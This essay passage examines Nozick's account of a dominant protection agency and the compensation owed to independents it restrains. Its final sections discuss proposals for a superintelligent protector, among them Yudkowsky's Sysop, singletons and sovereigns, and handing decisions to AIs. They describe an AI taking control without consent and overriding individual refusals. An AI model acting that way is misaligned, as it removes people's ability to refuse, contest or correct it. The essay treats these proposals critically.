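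In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mack argues that enough competition to keep the agency's prices low and its service good would also prevent it from counting as a state. Without that competition, customers need some other way to keep the agency in check, and Nozick mentions no constitution. Mack suggests that an agency might bind itself to constitution-like rules to reassure potential clients. This is plausible while the agency is looking for clients, but it will have less reason to keep its promise once they have nowhere else to go.

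### Who is entitled to punish?

Nozick next asked whether the dominant agency is legitimate, by which he meant specially entitled to use its power. He compared it to a restaurant, which isn't entitled to your business however good its food is, but is entitled to serve you and bill you if you choose to eat there. Similarly, no agency is entitled to be dominant, but each is entitled to do what its clients hired it to do.

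Nozick thought the right to punish might give the agency something more. An offender owes his victim compensation, so only the victim or his agent may collect it, but punishment is not owed to the victim. Locke argued that everyone has the right to punish, because the law of nature would be useless if nobody could enforce it, and because people in a state of nature have equal rights, so whatever one may do to enforce it, all may do. He also asked how else a country could be entitled to punish a foreigner for a crime. Nozick added that if a government refused to punish some great wrong, perhaps because it had committed the wrong itself, an outsider might be allowed to.

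But it's hard to see how such a right would work. Sadists might race to be first. The offender could arrange for a friend to punish him lightly before anyone else arrived. If one person showed mercy, another could cancel it by inflicting the rest of the punishment. Nozick wondered whether everyone must therefore punish together or appoint someone to do it for them. He noted that this would be the only right people held jointly in a state of nature.

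If people hold the right to punish jointly, the dominant agency has a better claim to exercise it than anyone else. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 people in a territory are its clients. The agency would punish a robber without the authority of 10 people, while an independent would do so without the authority of 999. Nozick concluded that the agency, "having more entitlements to act", is more entitled to act. He thought this might explain why people feel that a state has a special legitimacy.

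The idea that people hold the right to punish jointly may explain the feeling that the dominant agency has special authority, but it doesn't justify very much. If ten people own a house together, nine can't sell it without the tenth, and if 1,000 people jointly hold a right to punish, 990 can't use it as they like. Nozick would need a rule that most of the holders may act for all of them, and the independents never agreed to one. Nor does the argument apply to compensation, which only the victim has the right to collect, however many people have hired the agency. When an independent comes to take back what a client stole from him, the agency can only object, as before, that his method is dangerous.

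Nozick also compared an agency to a shop where teenagers meet. They go there because the others do, although its owner has no right to their company. People who want a common protector might settle on an agency in the same way and come to think of it as the proper one. But a teenager who goes elsewhere or stays at home does the owner no wrong, and likewise someone who refuses the agency does it no wrong.

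### Justified, but over whom?

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distinguished whether a state is justified from whether it is legitimate, and held that the two questions need different arguments. We justify a state by meeting the objections of people who think there should be no states, for instance by showing that life under one is better or that it can exist without wronging people. A state is legitimate if it has a right to rule particular people. On the approach Simmons takes from Locke, a state's legitimacy over someone depends on its dealings with that person, and above all on whether they consented. In the same way, an honest restaurant that serves good, cheap food is justified in existing, but it may not bill someone who has never eaten there.

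The agency's clients have agreed to its authority, at least within the terms of their contracts, but the independents have not. Nozick's story about how the agency arose may help to justify it, but neither this story nor the agency's good behaviour gives it a right to rule an independent. On Nozick's account, it may stop Joe from punishing a client on the evidence of tea leaves because anyone in the client's position would have the right to stop him. That doesn't oblige Joe to obey the agency in anything else. It would have no right to conscript him, for example, or to make him send his children to school.

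One might reply that an agency is legitimate if everything it does is justified. A contribution to a symposium on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians objects that this definition confuses two judgements, which it credits Simmons with distinguishing. *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice* complains that Nozick himself wrote "confusedly" of justifiability, permissibility and legitimacy when his real subject was justice.

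If we keep the right to stop dangerous private punishment apart from the right to be obeyed, Nozick can still answer the anarchist who says that nobody may ever forbid private punishment. But his answer falls well short of defending ordinary government, which expects people to obey its laws because they are its laws, whether or not they have agreed to them or are endangering anyone.

### A history that never happened

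Even this limited defence applies only to an agency that arose as Nozick described, and no existing government did. Rothbard thought, in the essay Mises Daily reprinted, that a government could not make up for this by later becoming a minimal state.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mack doubts that the past can matter so much. He imagines a gang that seizes a machinery of force others built through years of murder and plunder. Its members then become sincere libertarians and, as quickly as they can, start using it only to protect people's rights. Mack thinks we should judge this state mainly by how it behaves now, and he cites Paul (1979) for the point. On this view, a minimal state does not need an innocent history. An innocent history may not be enough either, since an agency that wronged nobody on its way to power could start wronging people afterwards.

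The gang's victims may reasonably object that this judgement leaves something out. The reformed gang still uses weapons and money that its predecessors stole, and it presumably owes the victims something. But it could pay these debts and go on protecting people, so the objection is not a reason to deny that its present conduct matters.

If origins matter less than conduct, why did Nozick tell his story? Mack credits Ralf Bader (2017) with an ingenious reply. In Nozick's theory of property, if injustice helped to produce the present distribution of wealth, justice requires a move toward the distribution that would have arisen without it. Bader applies the same principle to political institutions. If governments grew large by violating rights, justice requires us to turn them into the institutions that would have existed if nobody had violated any. According to Nozick's story, these would have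 been minimal states. The story therefore describes what existing governments should become, even though none of them arose that way.

Nozick's reply to the anarchist needed only a possible history in which the minimal state arises, but Bader's argument works only if the minimal state is what would have arisen. If Childs is right that free competition leads to several rival firms, Bader's reasoning would require governments to break themselves up into protective agencies, as Rothbard wanted.

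Later in the book, Nozick describes another imaginary history, in which people arrive at a democratic state with unlimited powers by a series of permissible but unattractive steps. Mack points out that Nozick then has to explain why an imaginary history supports the minimal state more than the democratic one. Bader's version suggests he could answer that people would be very unlikely to take the steps to unlimited democracy but would have good reason to buy protection. The case for turning governments into minimal states would then depend on a prediction about what people would have done over centuries that actually went quite differently.

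Even if the prediction is correct, it concerns only what kind of institution would have existed, not who would have joined it. Some people would presumably have refused to hire the agency even in a world without injustice, and we can't now work out who. We can ask people alive today, but if some of them refuse, what others would have agreed to in a different history does not count as their consent.

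## What are the forbidden independents given, and does it make the prohibition rightful?

Once the agency forbids Joe to punish its clients on the evidence of his tea leaves, any of them can rob him without fear of being punished by him. Nozick accepted that such a ban leaves independents unable to protect themselves and seriously disadvantages them in daily life. He also accepted that an independent might have enforced his own rights for years without wronging anybody. So the ban falls under the principle of compensation, and the agency's clients, who are safer because of it, owe Joe compensation.

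Nozick thought the dominant agency should protect the independents it restricts. If one of its clients robs Joe, an independent, the agency must go after the robber on Joe's behalf, much as it would if Joe had hired it. This is how Nozick's ultraminimal state, which protects only those who pay, becomes a minimal state.

### Why protection

The clients could instead leave Joe unprotected and compensate him whenever one of them robbed or beat him. They would also have to pay him for living with the danger. Nozick argued that this would cost more than protecting him. If it were cheaper, people would not buy protection for themselves either. They would use the money to cover their losses, perhaps through a common insurance fund.

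The argument works only if protection is worth about as much to Joe as to the clients. They trust the agency's courts, but he thinks court hearings are a superstition, so the promise of one may be worth little to him.

The agency protects Joe only against its own paying clients, because they are the only people it forbids him to punish. If another independent steals his horse, Joe may still consult his tea leaves and go after the thief. The agency has taken nothing from him in that case, so it owes him nothing. In a territory of 1,000 people where 960 are clients, Joe gets protection against those 960 and has to look after himself against the other 39, while a client gets protection against everyone.

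Nozick says elsewhere that no state may make people support their poorer neighbours, but he argues that the clients' payments to Joe are not redistributive, because that word describes the reason for a payment. If you break a poor man's window and pay for a new one, you are paying for the damage, even though money passes from a richer person to a poorer one. Similarly, the clients pay Joe because, for their own safety, they have stopped him from doing something.

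### What Joe still has to pay

Suppose Joe used to spend 200 dollars a year on enforcing his rights, and the agency's cheapest policy costs 500 dollars. Nozick held that people who forbid an activity may deduct from the compensation they owe what the activity would have cost the person they stop. He had left this point open when he introduced the driver with epilepsy, whose neighbours may deduct the cost of running a car from what they pay toward his taxi fares. Joe can put the 200 dollars he no longer spends on enforcement toward the policy, so the agency owes him 300. It can give him the money or sell him the policy for 200.

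But 300 dollars is the right sum only if Joe can't comfortably afford to pay any more. If P is the price of a basic policy, M is the money he used to spend on enforcing his rights, and S is what he can spare besides, the agency owes him

P − M − S.

If Joe can spare another 100 dollars, it owes him only 200. If he could buy the whole policy without hardship, it owes him nothing.

The calculation also changes if Joe used to spend time but no money on his quarrels. The agency may not deduct 200 dollars for the value of his evenings, because he can't buy a policy with time. Nozick said that the agency may not leave a poor man to choose between being defenceless and taking paid work to earn the premium. If Joe has no money to spare, the agency owes him the full 500 dollars.

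A poor independent therefore doesn't have to worry about what the agency charges. If it raises the price of the basic policy to 700 dollars, Joe still pays his 200 and the agency must cover the other 500. A prosperous independent who used to spend 200 dollars a year, by contrast, must now either spend 700 or go without protection against the clients. Nozick asked why a harmless driver should bear the full burden of other people's safety, and the prosperous independent can ask the same about himself. Nozick would answer that the expense does not disadvantage him, as he said of the factory owner whose neighbours make him give up a cheap but dangerous process.

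### Why the clients don't all leave

If independents get cheap protection, clients might stop paying in order to get it too. Nozick expected this only on a small scale. Someone who can afford the policy gets no subsidy if he leaves, and a subsidized policy is basic and protects its holder only against people who still pay. If 400 of the 1,000 people in the territory stopped paying, each of them would have protection against 600 people and would have to defend himself against the other 399. Being a client therefore becomes more valuable as more people leave.

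Childs expected a worse result, in a passage Rothbard quotes in the essay Mises Daily reprinted. Subsidies raise the agency's costs, so it must charge its clients more. At the higher price some of them would rather be independents, so the agency has to subsidise them as well, and so on until only a few rich enthusiasts are paying. For example, if 100 independents each receive 300 dollars, the yearly fee for the other 900 people rises by about 33 dollars to 533 dollars, and some may decide that is too much.

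But most of those who leave at 533 dollars would get nothing for leaving and would lose their protection. The agency owes compensation only to people who use unreliable methods and whom buying a policy would disadvantage. The process Childs describes should therefore stop once the remaining clients can pay comfortably, and carry on only in a territory where most people are poor. A poor client does have a reason to leave. If he can spare only 150 dollars a year and has been struggling to pay 500, he could announce that he has taken up reading tea leaves and pay 150 for a narrower policy. Nozick would presumably say that the agency owes nothing to someone who takes up a dangerous method only to collect the subsidy, just as he gave nothing to the neighbour who plans an ugly building only to sell his promise to drop it. The agency would then have to find out which of its new independents sincerely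 believed in their methods.

### Can Joe turn it down?

Nozick said that independents may refuse to pay the fee and do without the service, but the ban still applies to them. If Joe refuses, he may not punish the client who robs him, and nobody will do it for him.

Childs gave the anarchist's objection that Nozick forbids people to turn to competing agencies and offers them the state in return. He publicly rejected the offer, then complained that "we can't reject it". Some of this is unfair to Nozick, since his agency may not forbid a rival whose methods are reliable, and Joe doesn't have to accept anyone's protection. But Joe can't reject the ban, and that is still a serious complaint, because only the freedom to act on his own judgement would restore his position as he sees it.

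Rothbard adds, mistakenly, that Nozick "never considers the cash payment alternative", which economists who favour compensation usually prefer because people can spend cash as they like. Nozick says that the clients must supply enough "in money or in kind", and that when the agency pays the difference between its fee and Joe's old expenses, it will almost always get the money back as part payment for a policy. So Joe could apparently keep his 300 dollars and buy a fiercer dog.

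But cash would not fully answer the objection. Before the ban, Joe could threaten to punish a client who robbed him, and the threat was worth something to him even in years when nobody robbed him. He can't buy back the ability to make that threat with 300 dollars. He could buy protection from another agency, but only one whose methods are reliable enough for the dominant agency to allow, and Joe trusts reliable methods no more than he trusts the agency.

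### Who decides how much?

Rothbard also thinks nobody can know how much compensation to pay. When someone buys a newspaper for 15 cents, we learn only that he preferred the newspaper to the 15 cents at that moment. If a vandal slashes a painting that its owner could have sold for 2,000 dollars, the owner may have valued it at far more than that. We can't find out by asking him, because he could exaggerate to get more money. Rothbard objects that the minimal state compensates everyone uniformly even though people value things differently.

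Nozick's compensation varies with what each independent used to spend and what he can spare. Because it covers only disadvantages, the agency doesn't need to know how much an independent loved enforcing his own rights. The agency can establish the price of a policy and the cost of hired helpers more easily than what an independent can comfortably spare, and he may hide his savings if he has a reason to look poor.

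The worry about who decides is more serious. The agency judges whether Joe's method is unreliable, whether the ban disadvantages him, and how much he can afford. It also sets the price of the policy. If Joe thinks he can spare nothing and the agency thinks he can spare 100 dollars, its clients save money when the agency's opinion prevails. Nozick gives Joe nobody to appeal to. An agency that wanted to look fair could let an outside arbitrator set the sums, which Nozick's argument permits but does not require.

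### The anarchist whom no payment would satisfy

Rothbard then imagines a committed anarchist who is horrified to see a state emerge. No amount of money would make up for his grief. Rothbard thinks one such person is enough to defeat Nozick's argument, because the state would have emerged without compensating everyone it harmed.

This would be true if Nozick had promised to leave everybody at least as well off as before. But he promised only to remove the disadvantage that the ban causes, and he measured disadvantage against the normal situation of other people. Other people in the territory don't punish robbers themselves either, and they live normally under the agency's protection. If the anarchist has the same protection at a price he can afford, the ban has not disadvantaged him relative to them. He gets his policy but nothing for his grief, just as the driver with epilepsy gets taxi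 fares but nothing for the lost pleasure of driving.

Some of this grief would not count under any rule of compensation. The anarchist hates to see his neighbours sign up, and he would feel that grief even if the agency never forbade him anything. His neighbours cross no boundary of his by signing up, just as the owner of a sinister-looking house crosses no boundary of the people it frightens.

But he may also care deeply about defending himself, and the agency has taken that from him. Nozick replies that the clients don't have to compensate him for this loss. He doesn't claim that the loss is small or that the policy makes up for it. An anarchist will ask why the clients may impose a loss without having to compensate for it.

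### Paying the people you confine

Nozick came back to this when he discussed preventive restraint, by which he meant any restriction on a person intended to make him less likely to violate other people's rights. Imprisoning someone because he is likely to commit a crime is the extreme case. Nozick also included making people report to an official every week, keeping them out of certain places at certain hours, and gun control.

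Many people object to preventive detention because the prisoner might never have hurt anyone. Nozick pointed out that supporters of a legal system cannot rely on this objection, since a ban on private punishment also stops people who might never have hurt anyone. If detention is worse, there must be another reason, and Nozick found it in his rule about future decisions, which excludes most detention. In a footnote he asked, but did not answer, whether the rule would still hold if the people who detained someone left him as well off as before.

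Where restraint is permissible, the people who gain safety from it must compensate the person they restrain. Compensation for a minor restriction may be cheap, and Nozick thought people should perhaps pay it even if the restriction disadvantages no one. Compensation for a curfew would cost more. Nozick thought detention would probably require full compensation because it disrupts so much of a person's life, which is why he suggested the resort hotels. The public could charge residents no more than their usual rent and food bills, and not even that if they could no longer earn what they used to. He also saw problems that hotels might not solve, since some residents would lose more than others by leaving their friends and work, and all of them would have to live among dangerous people.

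The difference between removing a disadvantage and compensating someone fully is large when a ban affects one activity, but may disappear when it affects a person's whole life. For most independents, the ban on private punishment is narrow. An anarchist who has built his life around answering to nobody might say that for him it is more like detention. Nozick would probably reply that this reflects the anarchist's tastes, since he can still do nearly everything his neighbours do.

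Nozick also asked why people who want to restrain someone don't have to pay him to accept the restraint. Besides his earlier point about unproductive exchanges, he answered that only the dangerous man can sell his own restraint, so if he asks too much, buyers can't go to a competitor. But Nozick noticed that if ten men were dangerous and their neighbours would feel safe enough with any six of them at home, the ten would compete to be among the six and the price would fall.

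The restrained person receives less than full compensation because Nozick gave weight to both sides of the dilemma he had raised about the driver. If the neighbours have a right to restrain the driver, they owe him nothing, and if they have no such right, they owe him everything he loses. Compensation for disadvantages falls between the two, but Nozick denied that he chose it out of uncertainty about which side was correct. He compared the right answer to the combined effect of forces pulling in different directions.

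The comparison describes Nozick's answer without giving much reason to accept it. If the forces combined in this way, the payment should fall as the danger rises. An independent who condemns one in three of the innocent people he investigates gives the agency a stronger reason to stop him than one who condemns one in ten, so the first should receive less. Under Nozick's rule, they receive the same if they are equally poor and spent equally on enforcing their rights.

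Nozick did change the rule for people too poor to pay, such as subsistence farmers, who may restrain a dangerous man if they make their own position about equivalent to his. He saw that "equivalent" could mean several things. Suppose nine farmers each have 100 sacks of grain a year, and restraining a tenth man leaves him with 20 sacks, down from 60. If everyone must lose the same amount, each of the ten loses four sacks. If everyone must lose the same percentage, each loses a little over four per cent. If everyone must end up with the same amount, each has 92 sacks, and the restrained man is better off than when he was free. Nozick thought this last reading might be unreasonably strong but did not pursue the question further.

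### The hiker in the blizzard

Rothbard holds that compensation never makes it right to violate someone's rights. He says that he may not walk into your house and break your furniture just because he is willing to pay for it afterwards.

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Joel Feinberg (1977) described a hiker in the mountains whose life is endangered by a sudden blizzard. The hiker finds a cabin that its owner has locked and boarded up for the winter. He smashes a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the wooden furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks that the hiker is plainly justified, but that he still owes the owner compensation for the window, the food and the furniture.

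Feinberg describes the case using a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You infringe someone's right whenever you do what the right forbids, but you violate it only if you also act wrongly in doing so. The hiker infringes the owner's property rights without violating them. Feinberg's evidence for the infringement is the hiker's debt to the owner. If the owner had no right against the hiker during the storm, the hiker might send him a present out of gratitude or sympathy, but would not owe him anything.

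Alternatively, we could say that the owner's right never covered emergencies. Russ Shafer-Landau argues that if the hiker may enter without permission, we can infer that the right contains an exception for cases like his. Feinberg objects that nobody has ever written out a right with all its exceptions, so on this view we don't really know what rights we have. The exception also doesn't explain why the hiker should pay for the window, unless we add a duty to pay.

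Another suggestion is that in a storm the owner's right becomes only a right to payment, as under a liability rule. Danny Frederick rejects this in *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013). If the owner had only a right to payment, a hiker who paid would not have infringed any right. Frederick thinks the hiker owes amends because he has wronged the owner, though permissibly. Chapman reports in his *Introduction* to a volume on compensatory justice that the philosopher Loren Lomasky takes a similar view. For Lomasky, a justified invasion of someone's rights leaves a moral imbalance that only compensation can correct.

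Rothbard's intruder and Feinberg's hiker may do the same damage and pay the same compensation. But the blizzard justifies the hiker's break-in, and the money settles what he owes afterwards. An intruder who breaks the window in fine weather acts wrongly however much he pays.

### When the owner refuses

The cabin's owner was away, so the hiker could not have asked him. The independents are present and refuse, so they are closer to a pair of cases that Judith Jarvis Thomson used against Nozick in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977). A child will die without a certain drug, and you have the only supply within reach, in a locked box on your back porch. In one case you are out of town and nobody can reach you. In the other, the rescuers telephone you and you refuse.

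Thomson thinks the rescuers may break open the box when they can't reach you. She sees that your refusal makes this look more doubtful, but she does not think a refusal always settles the matter. If the box and the drug mean little to you, it would be indecent to refuse, and the rescuers may go ahead. Similarly, if they could save a life by snapping a toothpick on your desk, they may snap it even if you say no because you are in a bad mood. But suppose they would have to burn the last photograph of your dead mother. Thomson has considerable sympathy for the view that they may still do it, but she does not share it. She thinks other people sometimes have to withdraw when something is of immense value to you and your reasons for valuing it are not suspect.

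This directly challenges Nozick's condition that a victim's refusal never counts as what made consent impossible. Thomson would presumably let John take Sam's rope to save his drowning daughter, since the rope has no special value to Sam. Frederick goes further in one respect. He imagines that the owner is in the cabin when the hiker arrives and tells her to go away because it is private property. Frederick says that she may force her way in, but that she should then generally pay for what she uses, and the owner should apologise for refusing her.

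Thomson also thinks that the rescuers must offer to pay afterwards, though you may decline the money. She doesn't call it compensation, because she thinks its purpose is to share a burden fairly. Suppose four people broke in to save the child, and it costs 100 dollars to replace the drug and repair the box. If all five of you should bear an equal share, you bear 20 dollars and they owe you 80. If they owed you the full 100, they would be meeting the child's need without any help from you.

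Jesse Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, doubts that people who infringe rights always owe compensation. Suppose a computer fault sends you an email from a friend's account, asking you to do something. You do it in good faith and it costs her a lot of money. Spafford thinks you have wronged her, but that making you bear the whole loss would be as unfair as leaving it all with her. He thinks the two of you should share the loss and that you should apologise.

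Spafford's argument could reduce what the agency owes for honest mistakes. Nozick required full compensation for delaying an independent whose method was unknown and proves reliable, while Spafford might split the cost of the delay. The argument does little to excuse the clients from paying Joe, because they impose the ban on purpose, knowing what he will lose, and it makes them safer. Spafford takes seriously the idea that whoever benefits from an infringement should bear its costs. One of his objections is that the person who benefits is sometimes not the person who committed the infringement, but in Joe's case the clients both committed it and benefit from it.

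### Does Joe fit the pattern?

On Nozick's view, as in the hiker's case, something other than the compensation has to justify the act. The agency may stop Joe because he is about to beat someone without a good way of telling whether that person is innocent. If it mistakes a careful independent for a dangerous one and forbids him to act, it wrongs him even if it gives him free protection for life, just as someone who breaks into the cabin on a sunny day wrongs the owner even if he pays for the window.

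But payment matters more in Nozick's theory than in Feinberg's. Feinberg's hiker may break the window to keep from freezing even if he is penniless, though he will owe the money afterwards. Nozick's clients have a right to forbid Joe to act only if they compensate him, and if they can afford to pay and don't, the ban itself is wrong. Thomson mentions a view of rights closer to Nozick's. You might have a right that nobody open your box without consent, and a stronger right that nobody open it without consent *and* without repaying you. Rescuers who can repay you would infringe only the weaker right and may go ahead, while those who can't would violate the stronger one. Thomson has no objection to such a right, though she prefers to explain her cases by how much the owner values the thing. Nozick's exception for poor communities brings him closer to Feinberg, because the farmers may restrain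 a dangerous man even if they can pay only part of what he loses.

The sums differ as well. The hiker must pay for the furniture even if the owner is rich and hardly notices the loss, whereas a rich independent gets nothing. One difference is that the cabin's owner had not endangered anybody, while Joe endangers the clients. Another of Feinberg's examples bears on this. An aggressor drives a tank at you with a child tied to the front, and you can save yourself only by blowing it up. Feinberg thinks you may do so and owe the aggressor nothing, but have a strong obligation to set things straight somehow with the child's parents. He also quotes Thomson's view that if you kill someone who threatens your life through no fault of his own, you owe compensation.

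Joe is somewhere between the aggressor and the child. He means no wrong, but he chooses to beat people, and he could wait for better evidence. So it seems reasonable for him to get more than the aggressor and perhaps less than the child's family. This is a better argument for paying him only part of his loss than Nozick's comparison with forces. But it doesn't support a payment that falls to nothing when Joe is well off. If the clients treated their safety as a burden to share equally, as Thomson treats the child's rescue, Joe and the 960 clients would each bear about 31 cents of the 300 dollars a year that the ban costs him, whether he was rich or poor.

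Thomson's cases also raise doubt about whether the agency needs the ban at all. She imagines Nozick objecting that rescuers who have plenty of the drug themselves may not take it from someone else. Suppose the agency could protect a client by posting a guard at his door until it had looked into Joe's complaint. It would then pay for its clients' safety itself and forbid Joe nothing beyond the assault. If guards are affordable, a general ban on Joe's methods looks more like taking his drug when the agency has plenty of its own. Nozick could answer that guarding every client against every independent would cost far too much, and that a guard who stops Joe at the door is enforcing the same ban.

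Some anarchists would find no payment enough. On Thomson's view, the more someone values a thing, the stronger his right to it, leaving aside irrational or immoral preferences. Such an anarchist values enforcing his own rights about as much as anyone values anything, so Thomson might give his refusal more weight than Nozick does. But the owner of the photograph threatens nobody by keeping it. The anarchist's desire to punish his own robbers, however strong, does not give him a right to beat a client who may have robbed no one.

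What Joe cares about does affect how far the ban extends. The hiker may stay in the cabin until the storm ends, but has no claim to return in the summer. Likewise, the agency may stop Joe while he is about to use a method that endangers its clients, but the ban must end if he adopts a reliable one. While the ban lasts, the agency must offer him protection, as Thomson's rescuers must offer you money. His refusal does not make the ban wrong, but the offer does not give the agency a right to rule him, which on Simmons's account it could get only from his consent.

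## Who has proposed a superintelligent protector, and what would it mean to refuse one?

Nozick's agency can stop Joe because it is stronger than he is, but it is still a firm run by people and can lose customers to a rival. Some writers on artificial intelligence have imagined a protector that nobody could rival. They disagree about whether anyone should want one, and most have written little about the people who would refuse it.

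### The Sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) discussed how to build an AI that would reliably benefit people, and imagined it becoming far more capable than they are. He expected it to choose to become a protector in what he called the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a computer network. One superintelligence would become the operating system of the Solar System, and later of all the space that people settled. It would let people live as they liked but step in if anyone tried to abuse another mind.

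Yudkowsky started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in many separate communities. He asked why they would stay at peace if each community had its own superintelligence. If attack is easier than defence, one of these AIs will sooner or later be an aggressor and destroy everyone it can reach. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If one new superintelligence in a hundred is an aggressor, the chance that none has appeared is about 37 per cent after a hundred and less than 1 per cent after five hundred. He thought it would be even worse if defence were easier, because a ruling class could torture trillions of people behind defences that nobody could break.

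Nozick's agency becomes dominant because people choose to hire it, but nobody hires the Sysop. An AI decides that the arrangement is best and puts it into effect.

Yudkowsky considered people who would want no part in this future. In his scenario, everyone alive could move their mind onto a computer and receive an equal share of the Solar System, stay on "Old Earth", or stay for a while to think about it. He called people who keep to human bodies and twentieth-century technology "pedestrians", and said they still have rights. He thought it would be fair to leave them the planet if their share of humanity was at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Earth has about three millionths of that mass, so 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough.

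The pedestrians could decline everything the Sysop offered, but they could not leave its jurisdiction or refuse its rules. It would keep a presence on Earth, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes", to stop anyone from taking over the other inhabitants or creating an AI on a home computer in order to torment it. Someone who hated interference might never notice the Sysop until he tried to turn some of his own matter into a laser aimed at your house and got an error message.

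### Would the Sysop need anyone's agreement?

Yudkowsky said that the AI, not its programmers, would decide whether to have a Sysop, based on its moral aims and the facts. He listed some claims that would rule out a Sysop if true. One was that no single entity can be trusted with power. Another was that the frustration of people who "just plain hate Sysops" would outweigh the frustration of people in the communities where torture went on. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to respect individual rights, but on this last point it would count a refusal as a harm and weigh it against other harms. Nozick introduced side constraints to rule out this kind of weighing.

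On a mailing list, Jim Fehlinger asked whether a person could split off a private universe and leave the Sysop for good, whether a friend could come too, and whether everyone could agree to leave together. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied to Fehlinger's other worries but not to these questions. He mentioned leaving "Sysop-free" only for the case where some catastrophe had already broken the arrangement. His own argument suggests that the Sysop would have a reason to keep everyone in, including people who only wanted to be left alone, because someone who left by themselves could create minds to torture and a group that left together might include a torturer.

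*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a different aim for the AI, suggesting that it should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky thought Fred really wanted box B.

If Fred refuses a superintelligent protector because he believes it will enslave him, the protector may conclude that a better-informed Fred would have accepted, and could override his refusal. Yudkowsky saw this danger when humans make such judgments about each other. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to know better. But he thought that different precautions apply to a superintelligence.

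He did include some protection against unwanted help. He proposed that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, though before he finished the paper he had doubts about building this rule in from the start. If humanity's extrapolated wishes were against the whole system, it would replace itself or shut down. This gives humanity as a whole a way out, but a single refuser would be one person among billions, and the AI would count what they would say if they were wiser, which may differ from what they do say.

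Yudkowsky no longer wants anyone to build such a machine soon. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a post by a blogger who heard him present the Sysop in about 2001, contrasts that talk with his current call for a global ban on superintelligence. He may not have changed his mind about what a reliably friendly superintelligence should do. In 2004 he already thought the hard part was building a superintelligence that did not wipe people out.

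### Singletons and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two more general terms. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he used "singleton" for a world order in which one agency makes the highest-level decisions and can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he used "sovereign" for an AI with an open-ended mandate to pursue broad goals in the world on its own judgement. He contrasted this with an oracle, which only answers questions, and a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one.

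The Sysop would be both a singleton and a sovereign, though an agent can be one without the other. A council of people could be a singleton without being a sovereign, and a sovereign could be one of several equally strong AIs. By definition a singleton can stop anyone who tries to replace it, but it might leave alone a person who only wants to keep away from it. A sovereign does not wait for permission, so a refusal affects what it does only if its goals give refusals some weight.

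### Handing over the big decisions

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. These AIs would think about moral philosophy and change their values as a result. Adelstein wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed several political forms the handover might take, including elected AI representatives and a gradual loss of human control that nobody formally decides on.

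What happens to people who object would depend on the form the protector took. Those who voted against an AI president would be an outvoted minority with whatever rights the constitution gave them. If people lost control gradually, there might never be a moment when anyone could refuse.

Others object to building a superintelligence without permission. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that over 133,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action to prevent uncontrolled development. He also cites researchers who think that building a superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition. Requiring consent would let people refuse a protector before it becomes too strong for their refusal to matter. But if everyone has to consent, one person can veto a protector that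 everyone else wants. If a majority is enough, the outvoted are in much the same position as Nozick's independents, whose neighbours chose an agency that they did not.

### Is a kind master still a master?

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argued that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would take away our freedom. He relied on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On this theory, someone dominates you if he can interfere arbitrarily in choices that you are in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to take account of your interests as you see them. Freedom is the absence of domination, so you can be unfree even when nobody is interfering with you.

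A dog with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only as long as the owner allows it. Laws also interfere with people, yet in a good republic they do not dominate anyone, because citizens can contest them and in the end can overthrow the government. Sparrow acknowledged that a friendly AI might ask people what they wanted and listen to their answers, but he argued that they would still have no check on it if they disagreed, since the writers who worry about superintelligence assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. People would also have a strong reason to pander to it, as pets do to their owners.

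A pedestrian on Old Earth who refused all services from the Sysop, the superintelligent protector, would be as much at its mercy as everyone who accepted them.

*The Politics of Dancing* (Yudkowsky, 2001) can serve as an earlier reply. It held that people fear powerful minds because the only minds they have known are human. A nonhuman superintelligence that did not want to boss you around could be as solid a safeguard as a law of physics. We don't say that gravity dominates us, though it could kill any of us. If the superintelligence took no interest in whom you slept with, your affairs would be as private as if they happened outside the Solar System.

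Sparrow considered a guarantee of this sort and thought it insufficient. We would still be subject to the whims of a machine that could harm us if it wanted to, so it would have to be *unable* to want to. He doubted that anything with such limits on its desires would be a genuine agent, and that we could impose them on a superintelligence. The doubt about agency seems too quick, since many loving parents could not bring themselves to want to torture their children and are still agents. His stronger point is that making a machine's motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of our interests. And if people cannot check its motives, they have to take its kindness on trust, which is what he objected to.

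Another reply is that people might have more control over their own lives under such a ruler than they have now. A commenter on Adelstein's essay in Forethought's newsletter pointed out that most people have almost no political power today, and thought it plausible that they could live freer lives under a benevolent emperor. Sparrow himself observed that many women and employees know what it is to live at another person's whim. Suppose a woman is afraid of a violent husband and of a boss who can ruin her. A protector could free her from both. It would still be her master in Pettit's sense, but unlike them, it would never interfere with her.

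Many people in her position would accept, and it is hard to say they would be wrong. Sparrow allowed that in some circumstances we perhaps should agree to become an AI's pets, though he wanted us to see this as a threat. But her reasons do not apply to someone who has no violent husband or boss and would gain very little by giving up his independence. The same reader also thought it would be hard to verify that the AI was aligned and would stay so forever. Another warned that whoever gained control of the AI would capture every institution at once.

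### Judging a ruler nobody can understand

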